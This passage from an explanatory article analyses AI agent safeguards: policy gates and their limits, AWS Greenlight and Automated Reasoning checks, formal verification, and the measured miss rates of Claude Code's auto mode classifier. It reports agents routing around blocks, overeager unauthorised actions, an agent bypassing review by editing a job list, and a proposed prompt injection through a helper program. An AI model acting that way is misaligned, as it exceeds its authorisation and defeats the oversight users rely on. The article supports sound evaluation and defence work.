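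For example, a rule might require a confirmation after every payment. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may have interfered with an agent that would have complied by obtaining a confirmation afterwards. Substituting a different action has the same problem. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money has gone and the rule is broken. Ray shows that a randomised gate can't meet both conditions with certainty either.

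Ray contrasts the gate with an older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can enforce this rule. It holds the payment back, waits for the confirmation, and then releases both. This works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation can happen while it is on hold. The developer has this option if the bank can reserve the money first and transfer it later. Otherwise the developer has to choose a different rule, such as "Make no new payment to a recipient whose last payment is unconfirmed." That rule is a safety property, and it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment per recipient.

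The theorem treats a blocked action as having no effect, but in practice the agent may retry, take another route or leave a job half done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agent rules and their enforcement. In one study, a check blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication. The result fits the theory, since a gate guarantees only that the agent won't break the rule it checks.

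### Checking the rules in advance

A developer with hundreds of rules would want to check that they make sense before using them. One basic check is whether each rule can ever block anything. A wording mistake could leave the assistant with a payment cap that never applies, and nobody would notice until a large payment went out.

Ray proves that for some policy languages, no program can answer this question for every set of rules. This is true of any language that has two counters that can go up and down, and rules that can test whether a counter is at zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a given point.

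Ray also describes a restricted language in which a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. Counters in this language only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but never with another counter. The language can express caps per recipient, quotas, "log in before reading data" and "send nothing after revocation", so it covers the first two of the assistant's rules. A gate may still be able to apply a rule outside the language correctly to each action as it comes, but the developer can no longer be sure that an automatic check of the whole rule set will always give an answer.

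### Why the personal-data rule fails

The assistant's third rule forbids sending personal data to anyone outside an approved list. If the assistant emails somebody's medical history to a person who isn't on the list, it breaks the rule at the moment it sends the email. The rule is therefore a safety property, and Ray's construction gives a gate that can enforce it. The gate works only if something else correctly determines whether each message contains personal data.

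Ray calls such a source an oracle. The lookup in the approved list is one, but the classifier that looks for personal data isn't, because it makes mistakes. Ray scored 23 language-model judges on a related task, separating attackers' instructions from ordinary requests, and none did it perfectly. With the classifier, the gate can guarantee only that no flagged message goes to an unapproved address, so personal data the classifier misses can still get through.

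Ray notes that sending doubtful cases to a human preserves the result only if the human's answers never permit a violation.

Sometimes a developer can replace a rule that software can't check with one that it can. Software can enforce "Send no email to unapproved recipients" by looking up each recipient in a list of approved ones. This prevents every email leak that the original rule was meant to prevent, but it also stops the assistant from emailing a new plumber. "Send nothing that came from the contacts file or the health folder" is less strict. It relies on labels that follow the data, as in CaMeL, and misses personal details that the user types into the chat. Each replacement is a different rule from the original, so an honest description of the product would state only the replacement.

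### From a sentence to a formula

Even when software can answer every question a rule depends on, somebody has to turn the rule from ordinary language into a formula. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* mentions "no bank transfer without approval" as a rule that a company might write for its agents. It has at least two reasonable translations:

- Loose: before every transfer, the user has approved some transfer.
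- Strict: every transfer matches an earlier approval in recipient and amount, and no other transfer has used that approval.

Suppose the user approves one payment of $450 to the landlord. The assistant then proposes three transfers:

| Proposed transfer | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| $450 to the landlord | allow | allow |
| $450 to the landlord again | allow | block |
| $450 to an unknown account | allow | block |

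Both versions are safety properties, and a gate can enforce either without error. With the loose version, a developer could correctly prove that the assistant never breaks its approval rule, yet the user would still have paid the landlord twice and sent $450 to a stranger.

Language models now do much of this translation, but there is little evidence on how well they do it. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark in which models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A single benchmark in a language with a different purpose doesn't predict how often a current model will get a payment rule wrong. More generally, the formulas that models write are nearly always well formed but much less often correct. Software rejects grammatical errors at once but accepts a well-formed formula with the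 wrong meaning, and everything the developer proves afterwards rests on that formula. Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem.

### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a set of filters for AI applications called Bedrock Guardrails. One of them, Automated Reasoning checks, combines an exact step with an inexact one. Automated reasoning uses software to work out what follows logically from a set of statements. Byron Cook, who founded AWS's group for this work, describes the checks in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026) as a way to filter out hallucinations after the model has answered.

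*Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* (sysdesign-wiki, 2024) describes how Bedrock checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A customer uploads an authoritative document, such as an airline's ticket policy or a staff handbook, and Bedrock produces formal rules from it. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, Bedrock translates the answer into the same formal terms and tests it against the rules.

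Suppose the handbook grants parental leave to full-time staff after 12 months. The formal rule might be

eligible if and only if full_time = true and months ≥ 12.

The chatbot tells an employee, "You started last spring, so you qualify." A person or program must translate "last spring" into a number before the software can check the claim. If the translation gives months = 9, the claim contradicts the rule, and the software will find the contradiction every time. If the translation wrongly gives months = 12, the software will confirm the chatbot's mistake just as reliably. The handbook can also be mistranslated, or it can be out of date, for example if the company changed its policy in March but uploaded the January version.

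In describing the logical step, AWS's *Prove It Part 1*, a blog post for startups, contrasts proof with statistical estimates and states, "There is no confidence interval." *Prove It Part 2* adds the necessary condition that the result is a proof given a set of rules and an input.

AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for its automated reasoning checks. Sysdesign-wiki's summary calls this "provable accuracy", while AWS's announcement of the general release in August 2025 used the clearer phrase "verification accuracy". A logical deduction is either valid or invalid, so the figure must describe how often the whole check, including translation, reaches the right verdict. "Up to" also makes it a best case, so customers can learn little from it about how the check will do on their own documents, particularly if these are full of words like "reasonable" and "normally". *Amazon's Mitigating AI Hallucinations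 Through This Mathematical Method* (Crouse, 2025) reports that automated reasoning works best where the material follows strictly defined rules.

The checks are therefore statistical overall, although they include a logical step. They may well be better than a classifier for questions about a ticket policy, because people can inspect the formal rules, and a wrong rule stays fixed once somebody corrects it. Their accuracy still depends on the cases, as a classifier's does.

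### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight applies the same methods to an agent's actions. AWS announced it at its re:Invent conference in December 2026 and offers it in preview. A year earlier, in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025), AWS had introduced deterministic controls that block unauthorised actions from outside the agent's code. Greenlight covers the whole path from drafting a rule to enforcing it, which Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes in some detail:

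1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the company's team decides which connections to allow.
2. The team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A large language model drafts rules from them.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for routes by which the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
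4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and then approves or rejects it.
5. Greenlight installs the approved rules outside the agent, either in a gateway that handles its tool calls or in a sandbox called Strands Box. From then on it checks each call before the call runs.

After that, the team can supply records of the agent's recent activity, and Greenlight proposes changes for people to review.

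The third step can find problems that testing one call at a time would miss. Suppose the assistant may copy files from a private folder to a shared one, and may also email anything in the shared folder. Each permission looks harmless, but together they let the assistant email out a private document. Software that checks every combination of permissions can find this route and show it to the team as a counterexample. If it finds none, it has proved that no such route exists in its model of the tools.

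Now suppose the shared folder also synchronises with a public website, and the model omits this. The proof is still valid, but when the assistant copies a document into the shared folder, using a call that every rule permits, the document appears on the website.

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, told the conference that Greenlight's logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and gives an agent no way to break "a specified rule", ITWeb reports. He argued that such certainty is needed because small error rates add up over many steps. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), the director of AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, says that customers get "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement".

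Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president for AI services, was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*). He said that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. Each company has to decide which outcomes matter and define their limits carefully. Greenlight can help reveal that the legal and finance departments want incompatible things, but people have to resolve the conflict. Bice called Greenlight one tool among several and said that AI safety has no miracle solution.

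The two accounts agree if "a specified rule" means the formula that Greenlight enforces. No call that violates the formula gets through, provided that every call goes through the check and the checking software is correct. "100 percent enforcement" is then an acceptable claim, though it omits these assumptions. Garman's "no chance of misinterpretation" goes further than Bice's account supports. A formula has one meaning, but a company that writes its rules in plain language relies on a model to translate them into a formula and on an employee to notice if the translation is wrong. TecnoAndroid makes the same criticism, that the proof guarantees only the translated rule and the possible error has moved to the translation.

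Bice's example shows how much work the translation can involve. Bice told Computertrends that an airline could give its agent the rule "never leave a passenger stranded", and compared it to the rules of chess, which fix how the pieces move without anyone having to instruct them. But a chess move is legal or illegal as soon as a player makes it, while a passenger whose flight the agent has cancelled may still get a seat tonight or tomorrow. The airline's rule therefore has the same form as "every payment is eventually confirmed", and no gate can enforce it as written. The airline could usefully enforce "never cancel a booking before the replacement is confirmed", though this wouldn't help a passenger whose replacement flight is then cancelled because of snow.

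In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Cook also says that the most frightening failures are silent ones, where a gap in the policy authorises the agent to do something its designers never intended. Cook says formal verification eliminates this risk, but it does so only for intentions that somebody has written down as properties to prove. In the same interview, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, says the procedure starts with a person stating "the property you care about". For example, if nobody states that private documents must stay off the public website, no software will check whether they could end up there.

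### Writing the scope into the claim

Engineers who verify software have had to learn how to word such claims. A well-known case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does what a mathematical specification requires. The project took about 20 person-years. Anderson had wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and seL4 gives an idea of how small that is.

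The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proof assumes. The hardware has to work as its manual describes. The assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the handling of the processor's caches have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory have to be trustworthy or controlled. The project also lists timing leaks, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take, as outside the proof. Readers of the list could therefore tell that the proof gave no protection against Meltdown and Spectre, flaws disclosed in 2018 that leak data through timing in common processors.

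A published list of assumptions also shows where to work next. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, made no mistakes. A later proof covered the machine code itself on some processors, so the assumption is no longer needed there. Proving that code matches a specification is of little use if the specification permits something dangerous, so the seL4 researchers proved separately that their specification prevents one program from altering or reading another's data, under stated conditions on how the system is set up.

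AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with Theorem, its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Many programs can reuse a library's code, so a proof about one library can benefit many products.

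One of the results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The limits are visible in that statement. It doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once, where some of the hardest bugs occur, products that call the library in an unusual way, or attackers who send longer inputs. A program can also avoid every memory error and still compute the wrong answer. Within those limits, the result covers every input, which no amount of testing could establish.

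Anyone can check a proof of this kind without trusting the model that wrote it. A small program called a proof checker goes through the steps and rejects any that don't follow. Even if the model is unreliable or dishonest, the result holds as long as the checker is sound and the proved statement is the one people wanted. People still have to read the statement to confirm that it is.

AWS relies on both proof and testing for its policy tools. Computer Weekly reports that AWS uses Lean to prove the correctness of the policy language behind its controls for agents. The proofs cover a Lean model of that language, Cedar, while customers run a separate version written in Rust. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2026 conference talk, about 100 million random tests compare the two every night. This is a strong check, but it samples inputs, so the claim about the software customers run is partly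 statistical. AWS could accurately say, "We proved our model of the language correct and test the product against it nightly."

### Proofs about the physical world

The proofs so far have been about software, but some researchers want to extend them to what AI systems do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or a bound on a probability. Ray counts existing guardrails for agents as modest examples of this approach, since each defines a language for rules and a way to check them.

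The argument for proofs is that they cover every situation in the formal model, while tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A capable AI system will meet others, perhaps because an adversary arranges them or because the system itself behaves differently when it detects a test. The usual objection was that proofs required too much labor, but the 123 libraries weaken it considerably, since an AI model can now do work that once took specialists years.

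Critics object that the main difficulty is applying proofs to the physical world, not the effort of producing them. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about symbols, which only approximate the physical world. Proofs about software work well because computer chips are built to follow their specifications closely. People, weather and cells have no such specification, and a proof about them also needs accurate measurements of their starting state. Dickson thinks we can expect at most a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time, which he considers too little for the threats that worry people most.

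A warehouse robot makes the disagreement concrete. The rule is that the robot must have stopped before anyone can touch it. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop, and the world model assumes that people walk at up to 2 metres per second. In half a second, robot and person together cover at most

(1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres,

so a robot that starts braking whenever somebody comes within 1.5 metres provably keeps the rule. Then an employee runs down the aisle at 6 metres per second and reaches the robot while it is still moving. The proof was correct, and the assumption about walking speed was false.

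Supporters of the approach can answer that the model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it errs on the safe side. If it allows for people moving at 10 metres per second, about as fast as a good sprinter, the braking distance becomes 5.5 metres and the runner is covered. But the robot will then spend much of its day standing still. A stricter email rule has a similar drawback for the assistant's user, because it stops every email to a new contact.

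They can also have the robot monitor its assumptions and switch to a slower, simpler mode when one fails. That helps if the warning comes early enough. The robot has time to stop if a sensor detects the runner at 10 metres, but not at 2 metres. The sensors also have to detect people reliably, and if they use a trained image classifier, the proof again depends on an error rate.

Both replies work where engineers can put a trustworthy bound on what the world might do. Engineers have long used such bounds on speeds, loads, temperatures and voltages in bridges and aircraft. The programme therefore looks promising for robots, power grids and other machinery, and for the software that runs them, but much weaker for harm that passes through human decisions. For example, a rule might say that the assistant must never give advice that leads its user to lose money. No one can say what the worst plausible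 response to a piece of advice is, so there is no bound from which to build a cautious model. For rules like that, a developer has to rely on statistical checks and on measurements of how often they fail.

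## What a measured error rate says, and when it stops holding

Anthropic and outside researchers have both published miss rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, ranging from under 6% to 81%.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the assistant's personal-data classifier gives a lunch invitation a score of 0.1, a message about a clinic visit 0.4 and a harmless joke about hospital food 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the joke and allows the clinic message. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks both, and raising it to 0.7 allows both. No threshold gets all three right, because the joke scores higher than the clinic message.

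Auto mode makes the same tradeoff through the wording of its instructions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding a second time. Auto mode blocks the action only if both decisions are to block. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of cases: 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

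| | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history.

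The information available to a classifier limits how good the tradeoff between misses and false alarms can be. Ray applies a standard result from statistics: for any given information and miss rate, there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate. Getting below it at the same miss rate requires more information.

The command `make clean && make` is a good illustration. It normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but the project's own files define what "clean" means, and in a badly written or malicious project it could delete the source code. A classifier that sees only the command has to treat both projects alike. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, shows a model what the command did, and then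 keeps or undoes the result. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. With six existing systems, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. (One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the range says little about Anthropic's product.)

A clearer rule can also help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, added examples and counterexamples to the rules that 23 models were applying to synthetic tool calls. All 23 caught more violations, and 21 also raised fewer false alarms. Jev 1.14, the best documented of them, caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%.

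Extra information doesn't always help in practice, though. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's own messages and the tools' output. Ray's result applies to the best possible use of the information, but irrelevant or persuasive text can lead a real model to the wrong decision.

### How precise is 17%?

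The 17% figure corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. A different 52 cases would probably have given a different number, and a confidence interval shows how different it might have been. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the formula

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. A method like this gives an interval containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. So the data are compatible with a classifier that misses one overeager action in eleven, and also with one that misses three in ten.

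The same formula gives 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic attempts and 0.3% to 0.5% for the false alarms. Both intervals are narrower because there were more cases. But the 1,000 synthetic attempts don't make the 17% any more precise, because they involve a different kind of action.

Anthropic had only 52 real cases because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the rate in the sample. The interval doesn't account for this because it covers only random sampling error.

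The formula for the false-alarm interval assumes that the cases are independent, but tool calls from one session tend to resemble each other. Ten thousand calls from a few hundred sessions would therefore contain less information than the same number of unrelated calls, and the correct interval would be wider.

### From rates to numbers of actions

To turn these rates into numbers of actions, a developer also needs the base rate, meaning the share of actions that are harmful in the first place. Suppose the classifier reviews 100,000 calls, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It will catch about 83 of the 100 harmful calls and miss 17. It will also block 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 400. So of the 483 calls that it blocks, only about 17% are harmful. (That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence.)

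In general, if π is the base rate, α the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, then

P(harmful | blocked) = π(1 − β) / (π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α).

The result depends heavily on π:

| Harmful calls | Caught | Missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

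All three rows describe the same classifier. For a user in the bottom row, almost every block would be a mistake, and the user might conclude that the classifier is useless although it still catches 83% of harmful calls. Because the miss rate is uncertain, the number of misses in the middle row could be from about 9 to 30.

The table also helps explain why Anthropic added the slower check. At 1 harmful call in 1,000, the quick check alone would miss only about 7 of the 100 harmful calls, but it would block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the slower check avoids about 8,100 of those mistaken blocks but lets through about ten more harmful calls. Anthropic says the agent can usually recover from a false alarm with one retry, so whether the slower check is worth adding depends on how much damage the extra misses do, which would be small if they deleted test files and large if they deleted customer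 databases.

Nobody has published a reliable base rate of harmful actions for auto mode, and the rate may change with how people write their requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which agents had harmless, authorised tasks. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of cases when the request stated what the agent was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed. (The 17.1% measures the agent's behaviour and is unrelated to the classifier's 17%.) A change in how users write requests could therefore multiply the number of harmful actions that get through, even if the classifier's miss rate stayed the same.

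### When a test finds no failures

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a prompt injection test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models.

A result of zero failures doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

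p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 720 attempts, the upper bound is about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent cases, and the bound would be about 4%. The appropriate bound is between the two.

The test also provides little evidence about what auto mode itself contributes. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could practise on the newer models might do better.

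In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation and suggests an attack that might get through. In this attack, the agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch model files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. Developers routinely follow instructions like these, so the classifier is unlikely to block the agent for doing the same. The 4% bound applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test, not to types of attack the testers left out.

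The 3/n rule also shows why testing can't establish very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million cases.

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would need about 114 years to see one failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

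Butler and Finelli also looked at a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it is as reliable as required.

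A classifier is quicker to test than an aircraft because a computer can run it on thousands of recorded actions in an hour, but harmful cases with trustworthy labels are scarce. A developer can generate unlimited synthetic cases, but a low miss rate on those may not carry over to real ones. The assistant's $500 cap avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't come from testing.

### Many chances to fail

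Low error rates add up when a check runs many times. If each of n actions has the same chance p of going wrong, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Matt Garman of AWS used this kind of calculation to argue for Greenlight. According to ITWeb, he claimed that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% success rate. That is about right, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 36.8%. But the calculation assumes that a single error ruins the whole job, and agents often notice and correct their mistakes.

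For a classifier, p has to combine the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action with the chance that the classifier misses it. Ray's version of the formula is 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ, where q is the share of actions that are harmful, β is the miss rate and H is the number of actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 16% over 1,000 actions and 82% over 10,000.

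Retries also give a harmful action more chances to pass. After a block, auto mode tells the agent the reason and asks it to find a safer approach. If the agent instead kept trying to do the same harmful thing in different ways, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would pass 98% of the time. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A simple counter can enforce that limit, so it restricts the number of chances even though each decision is statistical.

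The attempts aren't independent, though. A classifier that recognises a dangerous deletion will probably recognise it again in a slightly different form, so a retry is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. But an agent that has read the reason for a block may be able to avoid the block next time, which makes success more likely.

Anthropic reports a lower success rate for repeated prompt injection attempts than the formula predicts. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. For 100 independent attempts at exactly 0.1%, the formula predicts 9.5%. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would also round to 0.1% and would give about 6%.

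Differences between targets could also explain it. Suppose one scenario in ten is vulnerable, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are immune. The average success rate on a single attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in about 63% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 6.3% of all scenarios. More attempts would never take the total above 10%, but the formula's prediction would keep rising towards 100%.

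So the true chance can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If each attempt has an average chance of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts can be as low as 0.1% (when all 100 succeed or fail together) or as high as 10% (when no two ever succeed together). It can exceed 10% if the attacker learns enough from the early attempts to raise the success rate of later ones. Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that scored well on fixed sets of attacks.

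Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so tests on recorded actions can be misleading. Ray ran an agent through 949 attacked tasks with and without a classifier. The classifier reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a further 389 pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the classifier and five succeeded only with it. A more lenient classifier had a less clear effect: 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. A developer who tests a classifier only on recordings of an unguarded agent can't find the attacks that succeed only with the classifier, because the agent proposes them only after a block.

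### The same classifier on different cases

Auto mode's miss rate was far higher in the first independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each request made clear what the user wanted but left some doubt about which jobs, files or services the agent could change. The simulated systems also contained similar items, such as another job with almost the same name. Ji and colleagues decided in advance which targets the agent was authorised to change for each request.

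The agent made 253 changes, 142 of which affected something it wasn't authorised to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole requests, to allow for similarity between actions within the same request. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, about 20%.

Part of the explanation is that the classifier never saw many of the changes. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect and reverse them later. In the test, these folders held files listing the current jobs and the stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes deleted the job from the list instead. All 51 unauthorised changes of this kind went through. Anderson's requirement that every attempt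 go through the check applies to classifiers too.

Editing a text file doesn't cancel a job in most real systems, so this route is probably less common outside the test. But some developers manage servers and data through files in a project folder, and auto mode's exemption would matter for them.

Even among the 91 unauthorised changes that the classifier reviewed, it missed 64, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the authorised ones it reviewed. The 70% is the fairer comparison with Anthropic's 17%, and the difference is much too large to be chance. But Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't directly comparable and that their result doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic collected actions that people had noticed as excessive during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The classifier can't see the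 output of the agent's tools, so it often can't tell whose job it is looking at. Anthropic also found that most misses come from misjudging consent, and almost every case in the new test requires that judgement, which would help explain the higher rate.

One of the four types of task, deleting old stored files, raised the overall miss rate from 64% to 81%. It produced 84 of the 142 unauthorised changes, and auto mode missed 93% of those. The test used only one model as the agent. Another model labelled the actions, although a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. The 81% also applies to auto mode as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

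Some of those changes followed a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo then tried a separate set Anthropic had not seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Results on unseen attacks are better evidence of improvement, because a developer can fix the particular cases it has been shown. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real traffic.

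The published miss rates for auto mode now include:

| Harmful cases | Number | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | not stated | 7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | Ji and colleagues |
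| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 142 | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

The versions of auto mode differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the cases. Even so, a single "miss rate of auto mode" would be close to meaningless. Any overall rate is an average, weighted by how common each type of case is:

β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + w₃β₃ + …

Suppose a classifier misses 5.7% of attempts to send data out, 17% of ordinary overeager actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. At a company where these make up 50%, 40% and 10% of harmful actions, it misses about 17% overall. At another company, where they make up 10%, 40% and 50%, the same classifier misses about 42%. Both companies could accurately report their own figure.

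Most evidence on safeguards for agents is weaker than this. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest grade for certainty, meaning that further studies will probably change the figures substantially. Each of the seven relies on one or two studies in a narrow area.

### Conformal calibration

A developer can start with the highest miss rate they would accept and find a threshold that meets it, instead of choosing a threshold and then measuring the miss rate. Conformal calibration is a way to do this that comes with a proof.

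Suppose the developer of the email assistant has 99 messages that people have labelled as containing personal data. The developer runs the classifier on all of them and sets the threshold at the lowest of the 99 scores. The next message with personal data will get past only if it scores lower than every one of the 99. If it is the same sort of message as the others, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100. More generally, with n labelled cases and the threshold at the k-th lowest score,

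P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1).

The proof guarantees the promised miss rate even if the classifier is poor. But if a poor classifier gives some private messages very low scores, the threshold will also be very low, and the assistant will hold up a lot of harmless mail.

The guarantee has two limits. It is an average over all the cases that might turn up, so a system with a 1% miss rate can still miss every message in a rare language. It also holds only if the labelled cases and the future ones were equally likely to arrive in any order, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Roughly, future cases have to resemble past ones. A new type of customer or a new email format can break this assumption without anyone noticing.

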